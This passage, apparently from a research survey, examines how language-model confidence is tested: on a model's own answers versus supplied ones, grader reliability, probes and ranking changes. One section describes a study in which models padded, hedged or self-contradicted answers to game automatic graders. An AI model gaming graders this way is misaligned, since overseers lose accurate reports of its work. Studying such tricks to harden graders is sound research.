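| The same, when the wrong answer is also a listed distractor | +0.083 |
| The model's own wrong answer, minus another model's wrong answer | +0.044 |
| Reference answer, minus the model's own wrong answer | −0.008 |
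| Reference answer, minus another accepted wording (TriviaQA only) | +0.114 |

The model gives a right answer only slightly more confidence than a plausible wrong one. It gives the right answer more confidence in 32% of pairs, the same in 46%, and less in 22%. If ties count as half, the right answer scores higher 55% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance.

Wording affects the model's confidence more than correctness does. TriviaQA lists several accepted forms of each answer, and the model gives the main form 0.114 more confidence than the first alternative, though both are correct. It gives that alternative 0.019 less confidence than a wrong answer from another model. Familiarity may be the reason, since on questions the model answered correctly, its own wording matched the main form 77% of the time and the alternative 18%. Testing confidence on a benchmark's reference answers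 therefore partly measures how closely their wording matches the model's.

The 0.044 advantage for the model's own errors more likely reflects what the model already leaned towards when it chose its answer than a small version of the ownership bias. Every answer in this experiment is in the assistant's turn, so any confidence this position adds applies to both answers in a pair, and the prompt doesn't name an author. Kim and Kang suggest a similar explanation.

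The two studies are therefore compatible. Moving the same answer between turns changes confidence by 0.16 to 0.27 on MMLU. Replacing another model's error with the model's own, in the same turn, changes it by about 0.04. The studies used different models and questions, so these figures are only roughly comparable. An experiment that put both kinds of answer in both turns would show how the effects combine.

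The models' weak discrimination might also come from suggestibility. In *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, Wang and Stengel-Eskin hypothesize that an unsure model relies on whatever claim the prompt contains. One of their examples asks how confident the model is that Kang Ji-hwan was born in 1980. A model that doesn't know the year may treat 1980 as a hint, and could do the same with another year. That would help explain how confidence in four competing options can add up to 243%.

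### Confidence that follows the question instead of the answer

Seo, Lim and Kim (2025), in *ADVICE*, make the stronger claim that stated confidence hardly depends on the answer. For each question, they sampled 30 answers from a model and computed its distribution over confidence ratings after each one. They compared these distributions in pairs using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical. Most of the divergences were close to 0 for Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B on three benchmarks.

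A model should give the same confidence to two sampled answers if they are paraphrases or equally good guesses. Seo and colleagues measured attention inside the models and found that the tokens expressing confidence draw less on the answer than on the question. But confidence still depends partly on the answer. In Kim and Kang's experiment, the models scored absurd answers much lower, though they mostly failed to tell plausible ones apart. Answers borrowed from unrelated questions got an average confidence of 0.183, while plausible wrong answers got 0.761.

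Confidence that ignores the answer can still do well on a model's own answers. Suppose half of the questions are easy and half are hard. The model states 0.9 after any answer to an easy question and 0.6 after any answer to a hard one, and it gets 80% of the easy questions and 40% of the hard ones right. Two-thirds of its right answers are then to easy questions, compared with a quarter of its wrong ones. Using the two-level formula from the 100-question example, AUROC is

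1/2 + (0.67 − 0.25) / 2 = 0.71

Confidence that depends only on how easy a question is cannot separate right from wrong supplied options. If half the questions are easy and each question has one right option and three wrong ones, easy questions supply half of the right options and half of the wrong ones, so AUROC is 0.5. The model's confidence could still help users decide which of its replies to check, but it could not help choose between candidate answers to the same question. This is one way that tests on a model's own answers and on supplied answers can disagree without any fault in the labels or prompts.

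The example's 0.71 is close to the 0.702 that Kim and Kang measured for stated confidence in a model's own answers. Their 55% for pairs of answers to the same question is also near the example's value for supplied options. Much of the apparent self-knowledge of models like theirs may therefore come from recognising hard questions, though the match could be a coincidence.

Seo and colleagues then trained models to make their confidence depend more on the answer. For each trivia question that a model could answer correctly, they sampled a wrong answer from the same model and rewarded the model for stating high confidence after the right answer and low confidence after the wrong one. Before training, AUROC on the models' own answers was between 0.50 and 0.56 for all three models on all three benchmarks. After training, it was 0.75 to 0.77 on trivia, 0.63 to 0.69 on MMLU and 0.58 to 0.59 on LogiQA,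 a test of logical reasoning.

They see this as evidence that ignoring the answer caused the poor calibration. The result is encouraging, but a method called ConfTuner, which trains confidence against correctness without contrasting two answers to a question, did better on all three benchmarks for two of the three models. AUROC on a model's own answers can also rise when the model gets better at recognising hard questions, so the improvement alone doesn't show whether the training taught the models to take the answer into account or to recognise hard questions. Testing the trained models on supplied answers as well would help separate the two.

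*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that the missing information may be present inside the model. It reports that a simple linear readout of the activations gives a well-calibrated estimate of accuracy, while stated confidence lies along a nearly unrelated direction (cosine similarity below 0.04, where 0 means no overlap). It also cites work in which models store their stated confidence at positions next to the answer and retrieve it later. That work doesn't necessarily contradict Seo and colleagues, because a model can store its confidence beside the answer and still base it mainly on the question.

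### Rejecting its own errors

A small study of GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, found a much larger difference between the model's own errors and errors it had not made. Chaurasia, Tan and Li, who reported it in a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, were trying to improve a training method that teaches models to admit mistakes. They trained two versions of GPT-4.1. The mistakes in one version's training data were wrong answers GPT-4.1 had given, while those in the other's were wrong multiple-choice options it never chose in ten attempts.

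Then they showed both versions a wrong answer to a new question and asked whether it was correct.

| Share of wrong answers that the model rejects | GPT-4.1's own errors | Foreign errors |
|---|---|---|
| Version trained on its own errors | 47% | 89% |
| Version trained on foreign errors | 27% | 89% |

The two versions accept about one in nine wrong answers from other sources, but they accept more than half and almost three-quarters, respectively, of GPT-4.1's own wrong answers. A developer who tested only wrong answers from other sources would think the two versions equally good and would expect that rate for all errors. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues similarly found that models were worse at judging their own samples than those of smaller models.

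Chaurasia and colleagues acknowledge that their results come from one closed model and largely from a single training run. They left out the original GPT-4.1 because they couldn't reliably classify its replies, so the figures describe only models specially trained to confess. This comparison also covers only wrong answers, so a model that rejected every answer would score 100%.

The main problem with this comparison is that it counts only errors the model never gives as foreign, so it can't separate the effect of an error's origin from that of its plausibility. Kim and Kang's foreign errors were real answers from other models, and the gap in stated confidence was only 0.044. The measures differ, but the contrast suggests that how plausible an error is to the model matters more than where it came from. An evaluator who wants supplied errors to be as hard to detect as the model's own would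 do better to use other models' mistakes than options the model never picks.

### Does a model have inside information about itself?

The scores discussed so far come from a model's output. A model's internal activations might also contain information about whether its answers are correct, including some that no other model has. If so, testing a confidence measure on another model's answers could miss the information that makes it useful on the model's own answers.

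Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, tested for such information with probes. To predict whether Llama 3.1 8B would answer a question correctly, they trained one probe on Llama's own activations as it read the question, and other probes on the activations of different models reading the same question. They repeated this for Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, on three sets of factual questions and two of mathematics problems.

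On the full test sets, a model's own activations gave no reliable advantage over another model's in predicting its success. But the models were right or wrong together on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematics, so a probe on Gemma's activations can predict Llama's success quite well just by detecting whether Gemma would succeed.

To remove this shortcut, Ashuach and colleagues tested the probes only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. They still trained the probes on all the questions, because a probe trained only on disagreements could learn to predict the opposite of the other model's result. The target's own activations now had a significant advantage on factual questions in all nine combinations of model and dataset, but no advantage in mathematics. The factual advantage was about 5% of the gap between the best other model's AUROC and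 a perfect AUROC.

The advantage is small. When the experiment was extended to include the larger Qwen3 32B, Gemma's probe gained 0.034 in AUROC on TriviaQA, or 6.8% of the gap between the best alternative and a perfect score. This implies an AUROC of about 0.53 for Gemma's own activations and 0.50 for the best alternative, so neither would be much use on these questions. Individual layers did better, with a gain of up to 0.081. Qwen3 32B showed a significant advantage on two of the three factual datasets.

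Restricting the test to disagreements also puts the other model at a disadvantage. If Gemma's activations partly encode whether Gemma will succeed, that signal mispredicts Llama's result on every question where the two models' results are opposite. But that would still mean Gemma has inside information, because the signal is specific to its own success. The advantage appeared in the middle layers and grew towards the later ones. Ashuach and colleagues think it reflects whether the model retrieves a particular fact from memory, whereas any model can detect the difficulty of a mathematics problem from its text.

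These probes run on the question before the model has answered it. They show that a model has a little private information about whether it will be right, but they don't show whether it can judge its own answers better than someone else's.

### Detectors on edited text and on other models' text

Some researchers have trained probes that read the answer as well. In *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?*, CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues (2023) used such probes to detect statements that a source in the prompt doesn't support. They worked with Llama 2 13B on three tasks: summarising news, replying in a conversation using a given fact, and describing a restaurant from a list of attributes. They collected natural errors by sampling the model's responses and having people mark the unsupported parts. They also created artificial errors by editing either an existing reference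 text or its source so that the two no longer matched.

The table shows the probes' F1 scores for detecting responses with errors. F1 combines the share of errors found with the share of flagged responses that do contain errors. The last column gives the score for random flagging, at the rate that gives the best F1 on natural errors.

| Task | Trained and tested on natural errors | Trained on artificial, tested on natural | Trained on natural, tested on artificial | Random alarm |
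|---|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.17 | 0.43 |
| Conversation | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.79 |
| Restaurants | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.94 | 0.71 |

When the researchers trained and tested probes on artificial errors, F1 was between 0.86 and 0.99, but the same restaurant probe did no better on the model's natural errors than raising alarms at random. The comparison is less clean for summaries, because the artificial set was smaller and its annotators had followed different instructions.

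CH-Wang and colleagues also ran the 13B model's responses through the 7B and 70B versions of Llama 2 and trained probes on those models' activations. These probes detected the errors about as well as probes trained on the 13B model's own activations. The change from natural to artificial errors made the probes less accurate, but whether the probed model had written the text made no clear difference. All three models belong to one family, though, and may resemble each other more than most models do.

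Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, tested five models from four families. They asked for long, detailed answers and had Claude 4 Sonnet check every name, date and citation by web search. They then trained a detector for each model on that model's own answers, combining a probe with small trainable additions to the model's weights. When they applied a model's detector to other models' answers, the AUROC was typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of the AUROC on the model's own answers. They also trained a detector for Mistral Small 24B on text from Llama 3.1 8B, and its AUROC came within 0.02 of that of a detector trained on Mistral's own text.

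Noise in the labels may have hidden part of the difference. A person who checked 50 items agreed with Claude's label on 84% of them. If all the disagreements were random labelling errors by Claude, they would shrink a true gap of 0.05 to about 0.03, according to the noise formula given earlier. The corrected gaps would still be modest.

All the detectors did better on text from smaller models than on text from larger ones, and the detectors built on larger models did better overall. Obeso and colleagues suggest that a large model's text contains facts that a small model hasn't learned and therefore can't verify. So an evaluator who tests a detector on a weaker model's answers would probably overestimate how well it works on a stronger model's answers, even though both sets of answers are natural.

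## Whether free answers can be graded well enough, and whether the rankings change

The main practical argument for supplied answers is that nobody has to grade them. Liu and colleagues made that argument in early 2025, when the usual graders were word-overlap scores and GPT-4o mini. If current graders label free answers about as well as a person does, all that remains of this argument is that supplied answers save time. Whether that saving is worthwhile depends on whether testing on supplied answers ranks models, or confidence measures, in the same order as testing on free answers. Most of the evidence on rankings is about models' accuracy, and much less is about confidence measures.

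### Choosing an answer without reading the question

In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) point out that listing the options changes the task from producing a right answer to telling the right option from the wrong ones. To measure how much the options alone reveal, they trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to pick the right option without seeing the question, then tested it on items not used in training.

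| Benchmark | Accuracy by guessing | Accuracy without the question |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA v2 (two options) | 50% | 83% |
| MMLU | 25% | 39% |
| MMLU-Pro (ten options) | 10% | 41% |
| SuperGPQA | 10% | 34% |
| MMMU-Pro (questions about images) | 10% | 51% |

Some of the clues are easy to spot. One MMLU-Pro question asks for a change in entropy, and nine of its options end in "J/K" while the right one is 0, with no unit. In another, the right option is much longer than the rest. Language models wrote many of MMLU-Pro's wrong options, which seems to make the problem worse. Removing the clues is hard. Other researchers built GoldenSwag as a cleaned-up version of HellaSwag, but the trained classifier scored 93% on it, compared with 87% on the original.

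These figures show that the clues exist, but models may not rely on them. Without the special training, Qwen3-4B got only 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone, and a model that also sees the question may not need the clues.

Confidence tests on supplied answers usually present one option at a time, so the model can't compare options to find the one that stands out. But the length and units of a single option are still visible, and both affect a token score. If correct options tend to be longer, a measure that penalises length will look worse than it is, even when every label in the answer key is correct.

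### How closely each method follows the model's real success

Chandak and colleagues then compared ways of testing a model on the hardest problems in MATH, a set of competition mathematics questions. Qwen2.5-7B wrote its own solutions, and a program checked the final answers. For each other method, the researchers asked how often it gave the same verdict as the program on the same problem. They report Scott's π, which corrects for chance:

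π = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the share of problems on which the two verdicts agree. Pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each method marks the model correct. A π of 0 means agreement is at chance level, and a π of 1 means it is perfect.

| Method | π |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek v3 (671 billion parameters) matches the model's answer to the reference | 0.98 |
| Qwen3 1.7B matches the model's answer to the reference | 0.97 |
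| DeepSeek v3 grades the model's answer without a reference | 0.72 |
| The model judges each option separately as true or false | 0.43 |
| The model picks from the listed options | 0.26 |
| The option with the highest likelihood counts as the model's choice | 0.07 |

The last three methods use supplied answers. Judging options separately gives an accuracy of about 50%, close to the 52% from answer matching, but the two methods' verdicts differ on about 28% of the problems, as implied by a π of 0.43 with accuracies near one half. When the model picks from a list, 85% of the disagreements with answer matching are problems that it gets right only when it sees the options.

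The bottom row is the closest to a token score on supplied answers, and it is barely better than chance. Mathematics is probably a hard case for this kind of score, because the likelihood of a bare option leaves out the model's reasoning. The table also shows whether the model succeeds on a question, not how well a confidence measure separates right answers from wrong ones.

No program can check answers in ordinary language, so two of the researchers graded about 800 replies each on MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The replies came from GPT-4o, DeepSeek v3, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-32B. The larger answer-matching models agreed with a human grader about as well as the two humans agreed with each other, and Qwen3-4B came close. Models that graded without a reference did worse, and multiple choice did worse still. The strongest models grading without a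 reference made more than 80% of their errors by accepting wrong answers.

Like the models, the human graders compared replies with the reference answer, since few people could solve questions from so many fields. The result therefore shows that models match answers as people do, and a wrong reference would mislead both. The selection of questions was also favourable, because the researchers removed the many multiple-choice questions that make no sense without their options or have several good answers. On GPQA-Diamond, 126 of 198 questions remained. On MMLU-Pro, an automatic filter cut 12,000 questions to 5,500, and the human graders kept 493 of the 800 they checked, so perhaps three in ten of the original questions are suitable.

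This selection would help supplied-answer tests as well, because it removes questions on which an option marked wrong is also a fair answer.

### Graders on less tidy questions

Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, tested graders without selecting for unique answers. Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B each answered 300 questions from TriviaQA, HotpotQA (which requires combining facts) and TruthfulQA. One person labelled all 900 answers, and a second labelled 300 of them. Their agreement was 0.81 on Cohen's κ, which corrects for chance and is very similar to π.

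The researchers gave each grading model different instructions. Under a strict instruction, the grader had to mark an answer wrong if it contained anything the reference answer didn't support. Under a factual one, the grader had to mark it wrong only if it contradicted the reference or made a specific false claim. If the reference is "Paris", the reply "Paris, which lies on the Seine" is wrong under the strict instruction but correct under the factual one. The table gives the range of κ over the three models' answers.

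| Grader | Strict instruction | Factual instruction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.02 to 0.31 | 0.62 to 0.78 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.19 to 0.53 | 0.63 to 0.77 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.69 to 0.74 | 0.71 to 0.76 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.23 to 0.37 | 0.22 to 0.47 |

Under the strict instruction, GPT-5.4 rejected 144 of the 147 Mistral answers that the person had marked correct. Claude Opus 4.7's grading hardly changed, so a capable grader may or may not apply the criterion the evaluator intended. ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap, scored between 0.35 and 0.47 with its threshold tuned on other answers from the same model.

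Most of the automatic graders agreed with a person much less than two people agreed with each other, and on Mistral's answers all of them did. Valjakka and colleagues conclude this about automatic graders in general, but on the other two models' answers the best graders reached a κ of 0.76 to 0.78, inside the confidence interval for human agreement (0.73 to 0.88). With the factual instruction, Claude Opus 4.7 disagreed with the person on 112 of the 900 answers (12%), while a κ of 0.81 between two people means that they disagree on roughly 10%.

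For short factual answers, then, a good model with the right instruction grades nearly as well as one careful person. Grading errors still add a fair amount of noise to a confidence test. By the formula given earlier, if 12% of the labels were wrong at random, a true AUROC of 0.80 would be measured as 0.73.

The confidence score should also refer to the same part of the reply that the grading criterion judges. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) prompts the grader to consider only the final answer and to use no outside knowledge. A reply with the right name and a false date passes under that rule but fails under Valjakka and colleagues' factual criterion. The first rule is fair if the confidence score covers only the name, and the second is fair if it covers the whole reply.

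Graders don't always follow the reference either. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) reports that language models often fail to apply a reference answer that conflicts with what they have learned. When the reference is wrong, this could occasionally lead a grader to accept a right answer. But a grader that shares a misconception with the tested model might also accept the errors that model is most confident about, which are the ones a confidence test most needs to catch.

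Deliberate tricks seem to be a smaller problem. In *Gaming the Answer Matcher*, Khatore, Sridharan and colleagues (2026) had two models pad their answers, hedge by covering several possibilities, or give the right answer and then contradict it. Scores nearly always fell. The exception was a very small grader, Gemma 2 2B, which gave far higher scores on GPQA-Diamond than the other graders, whatever the style of answer. Hedging turned a fail into a pass on at most 9.4% of the GPQA questions when graders had to choose between right and wrong, and raised the score on up to 49% when they could give partial credit. The second figure includes even the smallest rises. The study measured only whether the tricks raised scores, so it doesn't show that the graders' verdicts were right.

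*Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (2026) also found that models are better at judging whether an answer is right or wrong than at assigning partial credit. An evaluator who asks only for right or wrong gets better labels and doesn't have to choose how much partial credit counts as correct.

Long answers, however, are still hard to grade reliably. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026), Claude Sonnet 5 compared 100 biographical claims with the subjects' Wikipedia articles and marked 20 as contradicted. The researchers checked those 20 by hand and overturned 15. But multiple-choice options can't substitute for long answers, since they are mostly a few words long.

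### Grading errors that favour some confidence measures

Random labelling errors shrink the differences between confidence measures without changing their order. In *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) prove that the order can change when the grader's errors and the confidence score depend on the same thing. That shared factor is usually answer length, because the probability of a whole answer falls with every extra token and many graders mark long answers down.

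Suppose a model gives 50 right and 50 wrong answers, and half of each are short. A useless measure gives high confidence to every short answer and low confidence to every long one, so its true AUROC is 0.5. Now suppose the grader wrongly rejects 15 of the 25 long right answers:

| | Short (high confidence) | Long (low confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| Marked right | 25 | 10 |
| Marked wrong | 25 | 40 |

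The measure now gives high confidence to 25 of the 35 answers marked right and 25 of the 65 marked wrong. By the two-level formula, its AUROC is 1/2 + (0.71 − 0.38) / 2, or about 0.66, even though it only detects length. GPT-5.4 under the strict instruction could easily cause this kind of error, because it rejected answers for containing extra material. After Valjakka and colleagues removed such material, strict grading rejected 23.2% of correct answers, down from 52.9%.

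Santilli and colleagues found the same pattern in real data, with eight confidence measures, seven graders, four models and four sets of questions. Counting an answer's tokens or characters was competitive with the other measures when answers were graded by word overlap or text similarity, but came last when a language model graded them. On 450 answers that people also graded, language models agreed with them best. Santilli and colleagues therefore recommend language models as graders, but warn that a grader could share other biases with a confidence measure, for example if the same model is used for both.

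*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) shows how much the choice of grader can change a ranking. The table gives the AUROC of six measures on Mistral 7B's answers to NQ-Open, a set of real Google queries. The columns differ only in the correctness labels given to those answers.

| Measure | Labels from word overlap | Labels from GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| eRank (from internal activations) | 0.925 | 0.678 |
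| EigenScore (from internal activations) | 0.873 | 0.669 |
| Perplexity (an average token score) | 0.852 | 0.584 |
| Semantic entropy (variety of meanings among samples) | 0.836 | 0.729 |
| Length-normalised entropy | 0.718 | 0.645 |
| LogDet (from internal activations) | 0.628 | 0.508 |

Semantic entropy rises from fourth place to first, and perplexity's result drops from good to poor. On average across three question sets, semantic entropy was also the best measure for both models when the labels came from GPT-4o mini, but for neither when they came from word overlap. Giving the models five worked examples generally reduced the gap between the two kinds of label, probably because the answers then looked more like the references.

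In a check of 200 answers, people agreed with 74% of the errors that GPT-4o mini flagged, but with only 40% of those that word overlap flagged. Both figures are probably lower than they would be on ordinary answers, because the researchers chose the sample to include many cases on which the two graders disagreed.

Even a perfect grader depends on the accuracy of the reference answers. Meyer and colleagues asked DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 the same 100 TriviaQA questions, then inspected every answer that failed an automatic comparison with the accepted answers. Four of DeepSeek's 14 apparent errors and three of Sonnet's 12 were correct answers. In one case, the benchmark listed ten Grand Slam titles for the tennis player Jimmy Connors, and the model had correctly said eight. They also dropped a question about the origin of French fries because its answer is disputed. After these changes,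 measured accuracy rose from 86% to 90.9% for DeepSeek and from 88% to 91.9% for Sonnet.

Grading mistakes that change accuracy by a few points may not matter much for accuracy itself, but they can badly distort a test of confidence when the model makes few errors. After the corrections, DeepSeek had nine real errors and its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.956. If the four right answers mislabelled as wrong had the typical confidence of right answers, confidence would have separated them from the other right answers no better than chance. The AUROC before the corrections would then have been (9 × 0.956 + 4 × 0.5) / 13, or about 0.82.

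Using supplied answers does not avoid this problem. A test that used TriviaQA's reference answers would supply "ten" as the right number of titles and penalise any measure that gave it low confidence. A strong model makes few apparent errors, so checking them by hand is quick, but this misses wrong answers that the grader accepted.

### Whether models change places

Chandak and colleagues ranked 17 models on the questions that have a unique answer, to check whether a test that misjudges individual questions could still rank models correctly. Several models changed places significantly between multiple choice and written answers. Models tuned for chat, such as GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, moved up when they had to write their answers. On MMLU-Pro, Gemma 3 27B and a Llama model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek's R1 moved down. The rankings did not differ significantly when DeepSeek v3,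 Llama 4 Scout or Qwen3-4B was used as the answer-matching model. On GPQA-Diamond, accuracy dropped by more than 20% across models when the options were removed, and the best model scored about 60%.

Chhikara reported the same comparison for six models on short factual questions, this time with calibration as well.

| Model | Accuracy without and with options | ECE without and with options |
|---|---|---|
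| GPT-4o | 35.1%, 73.4% | 0.450, 0.037 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 20.4%, 65.4% | 0.612, 0.165 |
| GPT-4o mini | 8.5%, 47.4% | 0.750, 0.320 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.6%, 44.6% | 0.799, 0.367 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 5.5%, 45.6% | 0.799, 0.367 |
| Llama 3 8B | 4.8%, 44.0% | 0.810, 0.361 |

The top three models rank in the same order with and without options, on both accuracy and ECE. They differ by at least 12 percentage points without options, so adding options would reorder them only if it affected them very unevenly. The small models are too close together for their order to mean much. Options can hurt as well as help, and GPT-4o did worse with them on 137 of the 4,326 questions.

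The gain from the options is larger than guessing would produce. If GPT-4o had answered the same 35.1% of questions correctly and guessed among four options on the rest, it would have scored 51%. Some of the gain must come from recognising answers it couldn't produce or from ruling out distractors, which GPT-4o mini had written.

GPT-4o's low ECE of 0.037 with options is mostly due to higher accuracy, since the model had hardly become more cautious. Its average confidence, estimated in the same way as GPT-4-turbo's earlier, was about 0.80 without options and 0.77 with them. For all six models, supplying options changes this estimate by less than 6 points but raises accuracy by 38 to 45 points. A developer who expected the same ECE on open questions would badly underestimate GPT-4o's calibration error.

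Free-answer tests don't have to cost more than multiple-choice tests. Chandak and colleagues found that models write longer replies when they see options, because they often solve the problem first and start again if no option fits. With Llama 4 Scout as the grader, the free-answer test cost less overall than the multiple-choice one. The model wrote out its replies in both tests, however. Multiple choice can be much cheaper when the options are scored by their likelihood, because the model then writes nothing.

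### Tracking models during training

Skipping generation is most justified for developers who need to test a model many times during training. *From Understanding to Generation* tested eight base models of 1 to 7 billion parameters at successive checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. It compared accuracy on generated answers with two measures that take less compute: how often the right answer had a higher length-adjusted likelihood than the wrong options, and the likelihood of the right answer alone. The table shows each measure's correlation with generation accuracy over the course of training, averaged over the models.

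| Task | Right answer against wrong options | Right answer alone | Time saved with options |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.71 | 0.81 | 2 times faster |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 0.87 | −0.58 | 13 times faster |
| Reading (SQuAD) | 0.87 | 0.19 | 6 times faster |
| Code (HumanEval) | 0.86 | −0.19 | 131 times faster |

The paper's headline figure is a 35-fold average saving in time, most of which comes from code. Running all four tasks on one checkpoint took about 232 minutes with generation and 23 with options, so a developer who ran the whole set would finish about ten times faster, which is still a large saving.

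On TriviaQA, the likelihood of the right answers fell while the models got better at giving them. The researchers couldn't explain this. The models may have learned to phrase the same answer differently, which takes probability away from the reference wording. Comparing the right answer with wrong options would cancel much of that effect, because the wrong options lose probability too. The likelihood of the right answer did best on GSM8K, where the reference includes the worked solution. When the researchers scored only the final number, the correlation fell from 0.81 to 0.13.

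High correlations during training are easy to get, because any two abilities that improve with training will rise together. Scores on MMLU, which has different questions, correlated with TriviaQA generation at 0.85, about as highly as scores on TriviaQA's own answer options did. The option scores may therefore reflect general progress more than knowledge of the particular facts in TriviaQA. A developer can still use them to check that training is going well, and this explanation fits Chandak and colleagues' finding that likelihoods agree very poorly with generation on individual questions.

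The rankings of models also agreed fairly well, with rank correlations between 0.67 and 1. But the p-values match a comparison of five models, not eight, and five models can rank similarly by chance. The researchers recommend running generation occasionally. They fitted a line to the last three checkpoints and used it to predict the next generation result from results on supplied options, with an error of at most 5.4 percentage points on any task.

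Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, show that tests in which models don't generate answers can contradict each other. They ranked six Norwegian models that differed only in their training text. For one ranking, they scored the full text of each option and counted how often the right option scored highest. For the other, they listed the options with letters and used the probability of the right letter. The rankings had a Kendall's τ of −0.6, so 12 of the 15 pairs of models were in opposite order. The model trained on the MADLAD-400 collection came first in one ranking and last in the other. The two methods also combined scores across tasks differently, so the question format may not be the only cause.

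To choose between such methods, Qian and colleagues looked for scores that rise steadily during training, are clearly above chance and rank models in a stable order. In 26 models of 2 billion parameters, the probability of the right answer won 93% of its comparisons with other metrics, and accuracy won 6%. In three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, the figures were 63% and 37%.

This seems to contradict the −0.58 on TriviaQA, but the two papers evaluate scores by different criteria. Qian and colleagues measure how clear the signal is and state that a clear signal isn't necessarily a valid one. They also average probabilities, while *From Understanding to Generation* adds up log-likelihoods. If the probability of a right answer falls from one in a thousand to one in a million, the average barely changes, but the sum of log-likelihoods drops sharply.

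A small experiment in *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (Sorokovikova, Eremenko and colleagues, 2025) also supports using likelihoods. The researchers gave Llama 3.1 8B questions from MMLU and told it to answer as, for example, a woman or a migrant. Accuracy had an average standard deviation of 0.013 when they chose the most likely option letter and 0.020 when the model wrote the letter. Likelihoods are therefore less sensitive to irrelevant changes in the prompt, at least for this model, which makes small differences easier to detect. However, the most likely letter can still differ from the answer the model would write.

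### Rankings of confidence measures

These comparisons of model accuracy don't show whether the confidence measure that works best on supplied answers also works best on a model's own. Model rankings can change because answer options help some models more than others. Confidence measures are normally compared on the same model, so that difference doesn't affect how the measures rank. Whether their ranking changes depends on how well each measure handles a benchmark's distractors compared with the model's own mistakes.

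Even with perfect labels, the two tests would rank two measures from earlier sections in opposite orders if both were available for the same model. The measure that detects only hard questions beat guessing only on the model's own answers, and the one that detects only absurd options beat guessing only on supplied answers.

*MCQA-Eval* seems to be the only paper so far to compare the two rankings directly, and it found anything from near-chance to complete agreement depending on the grader's threshold. Studies of graders suggest that this result is hard to interpret because grading alone can change the rankings. In the Mistral results on NQ-Open, changing the labels on the same answers reversed the order of 4 of the 15 pairs of measures. A disagreement of that size between supplied and own answers could therefore come entirely from the grading.

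Differences between models and prompts are about as large. In Meyer and colleagues' data, stated confidence had a higher AUROC than P(True) for DeepSeek (0.956 versus 0.920) and a lower one for Sonnet (0.937 versus 0.959). Rewording the P(True) question for the same answers raised DeepSeek's P(True) AUROC to 0.944 and lowered Sonnet's to 0.927. Each model made only eight or nine errors, so all of these gaps could be due to chance.

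## How to decide which answers to test on

An evaluator can choose between testing on the model's own answers and testing on supplied ones by asking four questions in order. The question of where the answers come from comes before the practical questions about grading and error counts, because accurate labels don't help if the test scores the wrong kind of answer.

1. What is the claim about? "P(True) ranks answers better than the token score" is a claim about confidence measures, and it needs evidence from several models and more than one source of answers. "When this chatbot says 90%, it is right nine times in ten" is a claim about one model in use.
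2. Where will the scored answers come from in use? A chatbot scores its own replies, while a marking tool scores students' work. A system that picks the best of several models' answers scores a mixture, and its test should contain a similar mixture.
3. Can anyone grade free answers reliably? For short factual answers, a good model with a reference answer and a clear instruction grades nearly as well as a person. Programs can check code and many mathematical answers exactly. If grading isn't good enough, supplied answers will give cleaner labels, but the evaluator then has to narrow the claim.
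4. Will sampling turn up enough of the errors that matter? A model that is wrong 5% of the time has to answer about 4,000 questions to make 200 errors. At the two answers a second that GPT-4o mini managed on QASC, grading them would take just over half an hour. A kind of error that occurs once in 10,000 answers is much harder to study, because it takes about 30,000 answers to have a 95% chance of seeing it even once. The evaluator can add supplied errors of that kind as a stress test, with separate results.

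When a model's own answers are hard to grade, an evaluator can still learn something from them. In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) sample several answers to each question and check whether a confidence measure gives similar confidence to answers with the same meaning (stability) and different confidence to answers with different meanings (sensitivity). A language model judges whether two answers mean the same, which is easier than judging whether either is true.

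In their simulation, a measure based only on each question's difficulty had an AUROC of 0.83 but a sensitivity of zero. Of ten real measures tested on 11 models, most were stable but few were sensitive. The check can expose a bad measure, but passing it doesn't show that a measure is good. The sensitivity score counts only the size of a difference in confidence, not its direction, so a measure that always gave the wrong answer higher confidence would pass.

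### Four common cases

A developer whose chatbot declines to answer when unsure should test it on its own answers, with the prompt and sampling settings that users will get. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* recommends reading the token score in the prompt that produced the answer, since the chatbot will use it there. The developer mainly needs to know what share of questions the chatbot answers at a given threshold, and what share of those answers are wrong. The developer should count replies such as "I don't know" separately. If the evaluator marks them as wrong answers with low confidence, AUROC rises only because they are easy to spot.

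The same test suits a system that looks something up when it is unsure. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, had models answer trivia questions and then asked them whether their answers were correct. The confidence score was the probability of "Yes" divided by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No". Retrieving documents only when this score was low gave 95% of the largest possible gain in accuracy with 58% of the retrievals.

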